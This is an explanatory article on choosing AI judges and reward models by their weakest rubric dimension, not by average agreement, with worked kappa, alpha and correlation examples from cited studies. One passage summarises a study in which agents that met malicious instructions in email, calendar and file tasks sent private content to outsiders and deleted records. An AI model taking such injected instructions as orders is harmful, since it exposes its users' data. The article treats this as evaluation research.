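# Choosing AI evaluators by their weakest dimension instead of their average agreement

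## AI evaluators, rubrics and the measures of agreement

An AI evaluator is a model that scores or compares the outputs of other models. Developers use AI evaluators because human grading is slow and expensive, and because older automatic measures count the words an answer shares with a reference answer, which doesn't establish whether a medical explanation, for example, is correct. The practice has spread fast. In healthcare alone, Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, counted 7 studies that used a language model as a grader from 2024, 81 from 2025 and 46 from the first two months of 2026.

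Suppose a hospital runs an assistant that answers patients' questions and wants to choose one of three models to grade the answers. It has a rubric listing the qualities a good answer should have, and 300 answers that clinicians have already graded. Staff have each model grade the same 300 answers and compare its grades with the clinicians'. The usual method is to choose the model with the highest average agreement. The staff could instead calculate agreement separately for each quality and choose the model whose lowest agreement score is the highest. The two methods sometimes lead to different choices.

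### What an evaluator does

Most evaluators are either judges or reward models. A judge is a language model that receives grading instructions in its prompt, along with the question and the answer. A reward model works without instructions. Its developers train it on pairs of answers, one of which people preferred, until it gives the preferred answer the higher score, and it can then score any answer. It usually offers no written explanation, and its criteria, as *JudgeStealer* (2026) points out, come from its training data. Users can change a judge's standards by editing its instructions, but its verdicts may also shift with the wording of the prompt, the order of the answers or randomness.

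In pointwise grading, the evaluator scores one answer at a time, say 4 out of 5. In pairwise grading, it sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) notes that pairwise grading can catch differences too small to change a score, but the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of systems. Ten systems make 45 pairs, and twenty make 190. Pointwise grading scales better and suits tasks that need an absolute verdict, which according to *RealMath-Eval* (2026) include rubric-based grading and feedback to students. With either method, the prompt can include a reference answer. In a small test on mathematics problems, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases. When they had it solve each problem first and then showed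 it its own solution as a reference, that fell to 3 of 20.

A rubric states in writing what counts as a good answer, and each quality it lists is a dimension. Li and colleagues sorted the healthcare rubrics into eight types: behavior, communication, completeness, factuality, presentation, relevance, safety and utility. A single answer can score higher on some dimensions than on others. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) reproduce an example from SummEval, a collection of 1,700 machine-written summaries that people rated from 1 to 5 on four dimensions. The summary is about a 14-year-old footballer and ends by saying that he has attracted interest "from Barcelona to Barcelona." It received a 5 for consistency with the facts of the article, a 4 for fluency, and a 3 for both coherence and relevance.

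Some judges give a single overall score instead of one for each dimension. A template prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), for example, has the judge rate helpfulness, accuracy and clarity together with one whole number from 1 to 10. Nobody can check such a judge dimension by dimension.

A slice is a subset of the graded material, such as the answers in Spanish, the answers about medication or the answers from one model. Evaluators' performance also varies across slices. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared judges on four datasets, and no judge led on all of them. GLM-5.1 was the most accurate on a set of deliberately tricky pairs, at 90%, while MiniMax-M2.7 led on a broad mixture of topics and mimo-v2-pro led on a sample of votes from the public.

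Reference labels are the verdicts that staff check a candidate evaluator against. A program can supply them for some tasks, for instance by running code, but people supply most of them for open-ended writing. In *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025), three experts marked each of 1,994 answers as 0, 0.5 or 1 by comparing it with a known correct answer.

### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items on which the evaluator's verdict matches the reference label. It is easy to understand but also easy to inflate. An artificial example in the University of York's *Measurement in Health and Disease* applies directly to grading. In the grading version, a clinician and an AI evaluator each mark 100 answers as safe or unsafe.

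| | Judge: unsafe | Judge: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician: unsafe | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Clinician: safe | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The judge and the clinician agree on 10 unsafe and 70 safe answers out of 100, so their raw agreement is 80%. A judge that marked every answer safe would also score 80%, because it would match the clinician on all 80 safe answers, but it would miss all 20 unsafe ones.

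Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is raw agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater kept the same proportions of verdicts but assigned them at random. In the table, both raters call 20% of answers unsafe and 80% safe. By chance they would agree on "unsafe" in 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 of cases and on "safe" in 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which makes pₑ 0.68. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. For the judge that marks everything safe, pₑ is 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.80, and kappa is zero. Perfect agreement gives 1, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. Kappa also depends on the convention used to define chance. Under one definition in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, each rater tosses a fair coin, so pₑ would be 0.5 and kappa for the same table would be 0.6.

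Kappa can also make good raters look mediocre. Two raters who are each right 95% of the time, with independent errors, agree on 90.5% of answers no matter how many of the answers are unsafe. But kappa is 0.81 if half of the answers are unsafe and only about 0.45 if one in twenty is. Safety verdicts are often this unbalanced, which is why *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside the corrected figures.

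On a graded scale, plain kappa also treats a disagreement between 4 and 5 and one between 1 and 5 as equally serious. Weighted kappa penalizes larger gaps more heavily, but someone has to choose the weights, and anyone who does so after seeing the results can pick the ones that give the kappa they prefer. In the York page's data, a doctor and a health visitor each rated the health of 366 patients on four levels. Plain kappa is 0.13 for these ratings, and it rises to 0.23 with penalties proportional to the gap and 0.35 with penalties proportional to its square.

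People also disagree with one another, and the agreement they reach on a dimension is its human ceiling. The experts in *Judge's Verdict* reached an average kappa of 0.80. According to Haldar and Hockenmaier, SummEval's expert raters began at 0.41 and reached 0.71 only in a second round of rating. A judge with a kappa of 0.6 would be well short of the experts in *Judge's Verdict* but not far off those in SummEval.

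Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which two observers agree on six out of ten items and alpha is only 0.095. Alpha can be calculated for any number of raters and with missing labels, so it suits a panel of clinicians who have each graded only part of the material. It also depends on the type of scale. In another of the paper's examples, with four observers and labels from 1 to 5, alpha is 0.743 if the labels are treated as names, 0.815 if they are treated as ranks and 0.849 if they are treated as evenly spaced numbers. An alpha is therefore hard to interpret unless the type of scale is reported with it. A single alpha for a whole group also doesn't show which rater disagrees with the rest.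 If three clinicians agree closely, the group's alpha can still look acceptable when the judge's grades differ from theirs.

Pearson's correlation coefficient, r, measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. It equals the sum of the products of the paired scores' differences from their own set's average, divided by the square root of the product of the two sets' sums of squared differences. Spearman's rank correlation applies the same calculation to ranks, so it reflects only how closely two raters agree on the order of the answers.

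Neither correlation falls when a judge is consistently harsh. If clinicians score four answers 2, 3, 4 and 5 and the judge scores them 1, 2, 3 and 4, both correlations are a perfect 1 and raw agreement is zero. This is harmless if the hospital only wants to know which answer is best, but if it sends out every answer the judge scores at least 4, it will hold back the one that clinicians scored 4. Han and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a hypothetical judge that scores 0.3 points too low and has a correlation of 0.95 with people but a kappa of 0.45.

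Correlation also depends on how much the answers vary in quality. When answers are nearly equal, small differences of opinion outweigh the differences in quality, and raters who could easily tell good work from bad will look unreliable. For this reason *M-GATE* (2026), a test of multilingual ability, treats agreement within a narrow band of scores as uninformative.

### How 80% became the credential

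In 2023, Zheng and colleagues made AI judges respectable by reporting that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, as often as people agreed with one another. They had written 80 two-part questions, called MT-Bench, and collected answers from six models. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, then compared the answers in pairs, casting about 3,000 votes.

On the first part of the questions, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, and people agreed with each other 81% of the time. Both figures exclude ties and cases in which GPT-4 changed its verdict when the two answers swapped places. Including these lowers the figures to 66% and 63%. Agreement also rose from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for mismatched ones, so a test with many easy pairs will inflate any judge's agreement rate.

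In June 2023, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) added MT-Bench scores, graded by GPT-4, to a widely read ranking of chatbots and cited the paper by Zheng and colleagues as validation. The GPT-4 of 2023 is now several generations old, but Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), who retested 21 newer judges in *Reliability without Validity*, found that the habit of leading with one raw agreement percentage has continued. Zheng and colleagues had listed as a limitation that they combined accuracy, relevance and creativity into one measure, and they suggested that later work separate them.

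### The mean and the minimum

When each dimension is scored separately, the hospital has several reliability scores for each candidate but must still choose one model. It can rank the candidates by their mean score across dimensions or by their lowest, called the worst-dimension score. The invented candidates below, scored with kappa, show how this choice can reverse the ranking.

| | Accuracy | Completeness | Clarity | Safety | Mean | Lowest |
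|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| Candidate B | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

Candidate A has the higher mean agreement, and Candidate B has the higher minimum. The mean lets A's skill at judging accuracy and clarity make up for its near-inability to judge safety, which the minimum does not allow. However, the minimum discards most of the evidence by relying on one score, which may be low because the candidate judges that dimension poorly or because the sample was unlucky.

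Real reversals can be much smaller than this one. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports correlations between model and human ratings on the four SummEval dimensions. Gemini 2.5 Flash averages 0.60 and GPT-4o averages 0.56, but on relevance, the weakest dimension for both, GPT-4o leads by 0.51 to 0.49, a gap too small to be a good reason to prefer either model.

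### Four uses of an evaluator

How much an evaluator's weak dimension matters depends on how people use the verdicts. One use is ranking systems, as LMSYS did. Weakness on one dimension does little damage to a ranking if the systems are about equally good on that dimension, since their order then depends on the other dimensions.

Evaluators also pick the best of several answers, a method called best-of-N. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025), models wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and each of 20 reward models chose the one it scored highest. If an evaluator cannot detect a certain flaw, that flaw does not reduce an answer's chance of being chosen.

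An evaluator has a more lasting influence when its scores are used as training reward, because developers adjust the model so that its answers score higher. This training doesn't reward the model for getting right anything the evaluator overlooks. The score may come from a reward model or, as in *Open Rubric System* (2026), from a judge that compares answers criterion by criterion. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that a reward model's accuracy on the benchmark was a strong predictor of its performance in best-of-N sampling. For reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard form of such training, high accuracy was necessary but not sufficient for good performance.

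Finally, an evaluator can gate or oversee another model, deciding which answers can go out or which ones a person should review. Each verdict then matters individually, and judging clarity well doesn't protect a patient from a dangerous reply that the evaluator misses. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested judges on a similar task, checking chatbot replies to users with signs of psychosis against seven criteria, such as whether the reply validates a delusion. Overall kappa with the human consensus was 0.75 for Gemini, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi. On individual criteria, it ranged from a perfect 1.00 for Gemini to 0.34 for Kimi.

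## How a good average hides a failing evaluator

Raw agreement over a whole test weights each type of answer by its share of the test. Suppose 15 of the hospital's 300 graded answers are about drug doses, and a judge matches the clinicians on only 3 of those 15 but on 271 of the other 285. Its raw agreement is 274 out of 300, or 91%, the same as a judge that matches the clinicians 91% of the time on every type of answer.

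The staff would find this failure if they looked at the dose answers separately. Some failures are harder to find because the test barely measures the relevant quality, or because the average mostly reflects differences that don't matter to the decision.

### When the test measures something else

Norman and colleagues ran 21 judges from nine providers on three benchmarks in March and April 2026 and collected about 541,000 verdicts. MT-Bench's reference labels are people's preferences in 2,391 comparisons, while JudgeBench's labels show which of two answers is correct.

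The second test, described in *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), uses hard questions that GPT-4o got right on some attempts and wrong on others. Each of the 350 pairs contains a correct answer and a subtly wrong one. Of these pairs, 154 test knowledge, 98 reasoning, 56 mathematics and 42 coding. GPT-4o wrote both answers in every pair, so they are similar in style, and a judge gains little by preferring polished writing.

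Five of the 21 judges show how much the choice of test matters:

| | MT-Bench: raw agreement | MT-Bench: kappa (rank) | JudgeBench: raw agreement | JudgeBench: kappa (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.511 (1) | 96.4% | 0.841 (2) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 84.5% | 0.486 (3) | 79.1% | 0.545 (13) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.465 (5) | 66.4% | 0.283 (20) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.2% | 0.435 (15) | 83.1% | 0.653 (7) |
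| MiniMax M2.7 | 82.8% | 0.430 (17) | 86.8% | 0.715 (5) |

On MT-Bench, Llama 3.3 70B was within a percentage point of Gemini 3.1 Pro in raw agreement. On JudgeBench, where guessing gives 50%, Llama scored 66%, 30 points behind Gemini. A team that relied on MT-Bench would have preferred Llama to MiniMax M2.7, which is far better at recognizing a wrong answer.

The ranks on MT-Bench are imprecise. All 21 kappas lie between 0.376 and 0.511, so neighboring judges are less than 0.01 apart on average. Even if the 2,391 comparisons were independent, each kappa would have a standard error (the typical error due to sampling) of about 0.015, and the real uncertainty is larger because the comparisons come from only 80 questions, so Llama could easily have ranked tenth. On JudgeBench, the kappas run from 0.271 to 0.875, with a standard error of roughly 0.05 for a judge like Llama, so sampling error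 does not explain its low position there. MT-Bench separates judges poorly on the ability that JudgeBench tests. Norman and colleagues give a similar explanation, that MT-Bench measures alignment with preferences while JudgeBench measures objective correctness.

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 ranked in the top four on all three benchmarks. The exact order might change under other conditions, since Norman and colleagues used a single prompt template and switched off or limited models' built-in reasoning. GPT-4o's fall from 8th to 18th needs particular caution because JudgeBench consists of questions that GPT-4o itself answered inconsistently. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that this may make the test unusually hard for it.

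### Why kappa was so much lower than raw agreement

Norman and colleagues also report that raw agreement on MT-Bench exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for every judge. Chance agreement accounts for only a small part of this gap, though they attribute the gap to it and conclude that raw agreement greatly overstates judges' ability.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had a raw agreement of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511. Counting ties, a comparison on MT-Bench has three possible verdicts. If the three are equally common, two raters agree by chance a third of the time, and kappa should be

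(0.849 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.774

The correction for chance therefore explains only 7.5 points of the reported 33.8-point gap. Uneven labels would raise chance agreement, but chance agreement would have to reach 69% to bring kappa down to 0.511, and Norman and colleagues describe the labels as balanced.

Ties explain most of the rest. The raw figure excludes every comparison that people called a tie, while the kappa appears to include them. With chance agreement at a third, a kappa of 0.511 corresponds to 67% raw agreement over all three verdicts. That is close to the 66% that Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4 with ties included, which converts to a kappa of 0.49. They found 63% agreement between people, which converts to about 0.44. A judge with a kappa near 0.5 on MT-Bench therefore agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other, and its low kappa mostly reflects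 people's own disagreement over close answers.

The two measures also seem to be calculated from different verdicts on JudgeBench, where Gemini 3.1 Pro has higher raw agreement than Claude Opus 4.6 (0.964 against 0.956) but a lower kappa (0.841 against 0.875). Both judges are almost always right about the same 350 pairs, so their chance agreement should be nearly identical, and both measures should rank them in the same order. On the third benchmark, RewardBench, which has no ties in its labels, the gap between Gemini's raw agreement and its kappa is about 6 points, close to the 4.4 that chance correction predicts for two balanced labels.

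The kappas are still useful for comparing judges on the same benchmark. But working out how much of a raw agreement figure is due to chance requires calculating kappa and raw agreement from the same items, including ties.

### Differences between questions

A single correlation across many questions can also mislead when the evaluator's job is to choose among answers to one question. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, studied this with 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Each prompt had four ordinary answers, three from Llama 3.3 70B and one from a larger Llama model, and each answer had a reference score. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores across all the answers, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt.

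To find out what this meant in practice, Landesberg had the judge pick the best of the four answers and calculated its recovery:

recovery = (judge's picks − random picks) / (best possible picks − random picks)

Each term is the average reference score of the answers picked. Recovery is 0% if the judge does no better than a random choice and 100% if it always picks the best answer. GPT-5's recovery was 21.0%. If random picks averaged 0.60 and perfect picks averaged 0.80, GPT-5's picks would average about 0.64. It chose the best answer for 31.6% of prompts, compared with 25% for a random choice.

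Some questions get better answers than others. Most answers to a question about visiting hours will be good, and most answers to a question about a rare drug interaction will be weaker. A judge that gives 90 to every answer to the first question and 50 to every answer to the second will correlate well with clinicians' scores, but it cannot choose among four answers to either question.

The overall correlation splits into two parts:

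r = r_between × √(B₁ × B₂) + r_within × √(W₁ × W₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the shares of variance in the judge's and the reference scores that come from differences between prompts, and W₁ and W₂ are the shares that come from differences among answers to the same prompt. Landesberg reports that differences between prompts account for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% in the reference scores. That leaves 26% and 19% for differences among answers to the same prompt, so the second part of the sum is 0.27 × √(0.26 × 0.19), or about 0.06. The other 0.41 of the 0.47 comes from differences between prompts, so GPT-5's overall correlation would still have been 0.41 if it had been unable to rank answers to the same prompt.

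Ties made the problem worse, because when the top answers tie, the choice among them is random. GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and it gave identical scores to 67% of the pairs of answers to the same prompt. The reference scores tied for 16% of pairs.

On 7,000 pairs of answers, Landesberg compared GPT-5's separate scores with its verdicts when it was given both answers together. Direct comparison cut ties from 60% to 4% and raised recovery from 21% to 61%. In 3,662 pairs, the separate scores had tied even though the reference scores differed. When comparing directly, GPT-5 gave a preference for nearly all of these pairs and was right 78.5% of the time, so it could detect many differences that its separate scores did not record.

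The 61% is a best-case figure because choosing between two answers is easier than choosing among four, and 500 of the pairs contained a deliberately unhelpful answer that was easy to reject. In an exploratory best-of-four analysis, comparisons raised recovery from 21% to 51%, but almost no prompt had a complete set of comparisons. In a stricter best-of-four test that accounted for the cost of the extra calls, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each answer separately, both for GPT-4.1-mini and in a small trial with GPT-5.

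Landesberg repeated the main analysis with five other judges on 500 prompts:

| | Overall correlation | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The overall correlation was higher than the correlation within prompts for every judge, and in this comparison it was a poor guide to whether a judge was good enough for the job. However, it ranked the five judges in the same order as recovery did, so a team that used it to choose among them would have picked the best one. The correlation within prompts would have swapped second and third place.

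The mismatch can be larger when all the answers come from one model, which is how developers often use best-of-N. Landesberg tested this in a small pilot of only 24 prompts and found an overall correlation of 0.70 but a recovery of 2.2%.

### Easy cases and outliers

Landesberg's data also contained a fifth answer to each prompt, which a model had deliberately written badly. Including it raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21% to 67%, although the judge had not improved. Between two ordinary answers with different scores, it still preferred the better one only 68% of the time, compared with 98% when one of the two was the bad answer.

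Researchers in machine translation ran into the same problem years earlier. They use automatic metrics to score translation systems, and the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) tests those metrics each year against human ratings. For a long time, its main measure of agreement was Pearson's correlation across systems. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) found in *Tangled up in BLEU* that a few unusually bad systems could largely determine that correlation.

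Suppose people give four systems 70, 71, 72 and 73 points, and a metric gives them 50, 52, 49 and 51. The correlation between the two sets of scores is zero. If a fifth system gets 30 points from people and 10 from the metric, the correlation for all five is above 0.99. The metric still doesn't help anyone choose among the first four, which are the only ones anybody would consider using.

In the 2019 data, 22 systems translated from English into German, and two of them were outliers. Mathur and colleagues calculated the correlations with and without those two:

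| Metric | All 22 systems | Without the 2 outliers |
|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 |

BLEU counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a human reference translation, ESIM is a trained neural network, and YiSi-2 compares the translation directly with the original text. When all 22 systems are included, the three look like good metrics of slightly different quality, but without the outliers, YiSi-2's scores are unrelated to human ratings.

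Outliers can also make a metric look worse than it is. In Gujarati-to-English translation, most metrics scored one bad system too high. Removing that system raised BLEU's correlation from 0.83 to 0.97 and YiSi-2's from −0.57 to 0.82. But the metrics did misjudge it, so Mathur and colleagues advise against reporting only the correlation without outliers. An evaluator that misjudges a terrible answer may be more dangerous than one that confuses two good ones.

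In 2021, WMT changed its measure to pairwise accuracy, the share of system pairs that a metric ranks in the same order as people do. According to *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (2024), this reduced the influence of outliers but treated a tiny difference between two systems the same as a huge one. In 2024, WMT adopted soft pairwise accuracy, which also accounts for how confident one can be that one system is better than the other.

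A better formula does not solve the whole problem, because the choice of systems still affects which metric looks best. Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, explain this with the two main qualities of a translation: adequacy, meaning that it conveys the sense of the original, and fluency, meaning that it reads naturally. The human score adds up the errors of both kinds. If the systems in the test differ greatly in adequacy and only a little in fluency, adequacy decides most of the human ranking, and metrics that are sensitive to adequacy come out on top. Shayegh and Kazemi measure the balance as

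β = variance in adequacy / (variance in adequacy + variance in fluency)

A metric that measures adequacy perfectly but ignores fluency can still look excellent. If the two qualities are uncorrelated across systems, the metric's correlation with the total human score is the square root of β, which is 0.89 when β is 0.8 but only 0.45 when β is 0.2. The hospital faces the same risk if it validates a judge on overall scores. If the test answers vary widely in accuracy but are nearly all safe, a judge that cannot assess safety will still agree well with the clinicians.

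### Answers that people dispute

A test usually includes both answers that all the human raters agree on and answers that they don't. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, separated the two in data from software engineering. In one dataset, three people had rated each of 1,163 short descriptions of computer code from 1 to 5. Krippendorff's alpha for the human raters was 0.75 for the adequacy of the content, 0.52 for conciseness and 0.50 for fluency. When all three people gave a description different ratings, alpha was about zero for adequacy and below −0.2 for the other two.

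Those descriptions made up only 3% to 12% of the dataset, depending on the dimension and the programming language. Disagreement was far more common in a second dataset of 400 notes in which programmers explained their changes to code. Six people rated each note, and on nearly half of the notes their ratings were at least two points apart on a five-point scale. A judge's overall score on such data is a poor measure of how well it handles the clear cases, which it should get right.

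Splitting the data this way can also mislead. Across all the code descriptions, GPT-4-turbo agreed with the human ratings less well than a comparable human rater did, but on the disputed ones it appeared to judge adequacy better than people. He and colleagues suspected that the selection itself produced this result. When items are selected because certain raters disagree on them, those raters will agree poorly on the selected items, while a rater who wasn't part of the selection has no such disadvantage. To check, the researchers put a human rater in the judge's role and used only the remaining raters to identify disputed items. That rater showed the same apparent advantage. A slice that staff define by subject or language avoids this problem because its membership doesn't depend on the reference labels.

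### A rare category that every judge misses

In *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) had three judges grade the harm done by AI agents that encountered malicious instructions while handling email, calendars and files. The scale ran from 0 (no harm) to 6 (a chain of increasingly severe actions, such as sending private content to an outsider and then deleting the record). A program that applied fixed rules to the agents' logs supplied the reference labels for 188 episodes.

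| Judge | Raw agreement | Weighted kappa | Top-level episodes graded correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 0.90 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 86% | 0.88 | 0 of 3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 97% | 0.97 | 0 of 3 |

All three weighted kappas are above 0.8, a conventional threshold for excellent agreement. Yet every judge gave every top-level episode a 4. According to Owiredu-Ashley, the judges recognized the worst single action but missed the escalation that followed. Their average error did not reveal this, since overall they graded slightly too severely.

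The three episodes had almost no effect on the overall figures. Weighted kappa here uses squared penalties, so giving a 4 instead of a 6 carries four times the penalty of a one-level error. But with the mix of levels in these 188 episodes, a judge that graded the other 185 perfectly and gave these three a 4 would have a weighted kappa of 0.99. If it rated all three harmless, its weighted kappa would still be 0.93.

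Three cases are too few to establish how often the judges miss escalation. A judge that missed only 37% of such episodes would miss all three about one time in twenty. But all three judges made the same errors, so a shared weakness is a more likely explanation than bad luck, and replacing one judge with another or taking a vote among them would not have caught any of the three cases.

An average can hide poor performance even in a fairly large category. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) tested a small Qwen model on 485 items from RewardBench 2. With both a neutral and a strict prompt, the model passed their overall tests, which required it to select the benchmark's preferred answer reliably enough to clear a 75% threshold. But with the strict prompt, it chose the right answer in only 58 of the 154 cases (38%) that tested whether an answer had followed precise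 instructions. Usami and colleagues counted ties as failures, so in some of the failed cases the model may not have chosen a wrong answer. Either kind of failure would have been a problem for a developer who needed the model to check compliance with instructions.

### Errors that cancel out

Adding up scores across dimensions can hide errors completely. If clinicians give an answer 2 for accuracy and 5 for clarity, and a judge gives it 5 for accuracy and 2 for clarity, both totals are 7. Staff who compare only the totals will record perfect agreement, even though the judge was off by 3 points on each dimension.

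Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TraderBench*, offer a partial example. Their benchmark for financial AI agents has four sections that each contribute a quarter of the overall score. They took one set of answers, all from GPT-5.2, and had three judges grade it:

| Section | Judge: GPT-5.2 | Judge: Gemini 3 Flash | Judge: Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge retrieval | 50.6 | 78.2 | 49.4 |
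| Analytical reasoning | 87.3 | 81.7 | 68.3 |
| Options trading | 62.1 | 58.8 | 55.7 |
| Crypto trading | 47.4 | 47.1 | 47.4 |
| Overall | 61.9 | 66.5 | 55.2 |

Replacing GPT-5.2 with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge raised the knowledge retrieval score by 27.6 points but the overall score by only 4.6. A reader who saw only the overall score could mistake this for a modest difference in strictness. Knowledge retrieval is one of four equally weighted sections, so its rise added only 6.9 points to the total, and lower scores in the other three sections took away 2.3.

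The crypto trading score barely changed between judges because the benchmark bases it on the agent's trading results, not a judge's opinion. A quarter of the overall score therefore stayed almost the same whichever judge Yuan and colleagues used, which made the judges look more alike than they were.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were only 1.2 points apart on knowledge retrieval but 19 points apart on analytical reasoning. A team deciding whether it could safely swap one judge for the other would get a different answer for each section.

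The sections are small, with 18 tasks for knowledge retrieval and nine for analytical reasoning, so a few disputed answers can change a score a lot. GPT-5.2 also graded its own work. Yuan and colleagues had no human grades for the same answers, so their comparison cannot show whether the agent deserved 50 or 78 for knowledge retrieval.

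## Choosing the dimensions and slices to test

An evaluator's worst-dimension score depends on which dimensions people test. In the hospital's comparison, both candidates had their lowest kappa on safety, 0.25 for A and 0.60 for B. If the staff hadn't tested safety, A's lowest kappa would have been 0.80 and B's 0.62, so A would have won on the minimum as well as the mean.

The same is true of slices, so the hospital will notice a weakness in Spanish only if it scores the Spanish answers separately. Nobody can test everything, so the staff have to decide which dimensions and slices are worth labeling. The best guide is how they plan to use the judge: which qualities and answers it will grade, and which mistakes would do the most harm. Published tests also show where judges have failed before.

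### Breaking up the rubric

Each dimension in the rubric needs its own reference labels. The answer clinicians prefer overall isn't necessarily safer, so overall preferences can't replace safety labels, even though collecting only preferences would cost less. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), clinicians chose between pairs of answers and also rated both answers on safety criteria. In 46% of 5,162 votes, the clinician rated the preferred answer no better on harmlessness. It was worse in only 4%, so most of these cases were ties. A judge can match the clinician's choice in such cases without being able to recognize harm.

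One dimension can also cover several different skills. Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRICEVAL*, tested whether judges could tell if an answer had followed an instruction. Each of their 3,486 items consists of an instruction, a model's answer and one criterion to check, such as a length limit. They sorted the criteria into 13 types, four of which appear here with each judge's accuracy:

| Type of criterion | Qwen3-235B | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
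|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting items in the right order | 80.0% | 94.7% | 61.3% | 89.3% |
| Keeping to an assigned persona | 71.1% | 81.6% | 72.0% | 77.6% |
| Completing the task | 73.5% | 86.6% | 66.3% | 72.4% |
| Coherence over several turns | 91.0% | 89.0% | 75.6% | 74.2% |
| All 13 types | 77.5% | 86.2% | 71.2% | 81.4% |

Ordering was GPT-4o's worst type and gpt-oss-120b's best. A team that tested only the other 12 types would have put GPT-4o's lowest score at 66.3% instead of 61.3%. They would not have predicted this weakness from the other three judges' results, since all three did better on ordering than they did overall.

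The prompt format also affects a judge's accuracy. When Pan and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 all the criteria for an answer in one prompt, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on criteria the answer met and its accuracy on criteria the answer didn't meet) was 70%. Asking about each criterion in a separate prompt raised this to 82%. If the hospital plans to send its judge the whole rubric in one prompt to save money, it should test the judge that way too.

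### Difficulty, subject and language

Pan and colleagues also divided their items by difficulty. Four models checked each answer against its full list of criteria, and the researchers discarded every criterion on which all four agreed. The models then checked the remaining criteria one at a time. The 2,034 items on which they now agreed became the easy set. For the rest, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 read the four models' explanations, and the 1,452 items on which these two gave the same verdict became the hard set.

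GPT-4o's balanced accuracy was 84% on the easy set and 56% on the hard set, where guessing gives 50%. gpt-oss-120b scored 90% and 76%. The two judges were only 5 points apart on easy items but 20 on hard ones, so a team with an easy test might have chosen the cheaper judge.

The labels are less certain than human ones. Two people checked 160 of them and agreed with 85%. o3, which had helped produce the labels, got the highest score on the hard set, 85%. The procedure also discards mistakes that all four models share. These seem rare for this task, because unanimous verdicts were right 97% of the time on a separate human-labeled set.

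General ability is a poor guide to how well a model judges a specialized subject. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models choose the better of two AI safety research proposals and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. Fable 5 did best, matching the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs. Every other model scored within the range that guessing could produce, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models at other work. Each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points, so the test can't reliably rank the models, but none came close to the researchers' estimated score of 77%.

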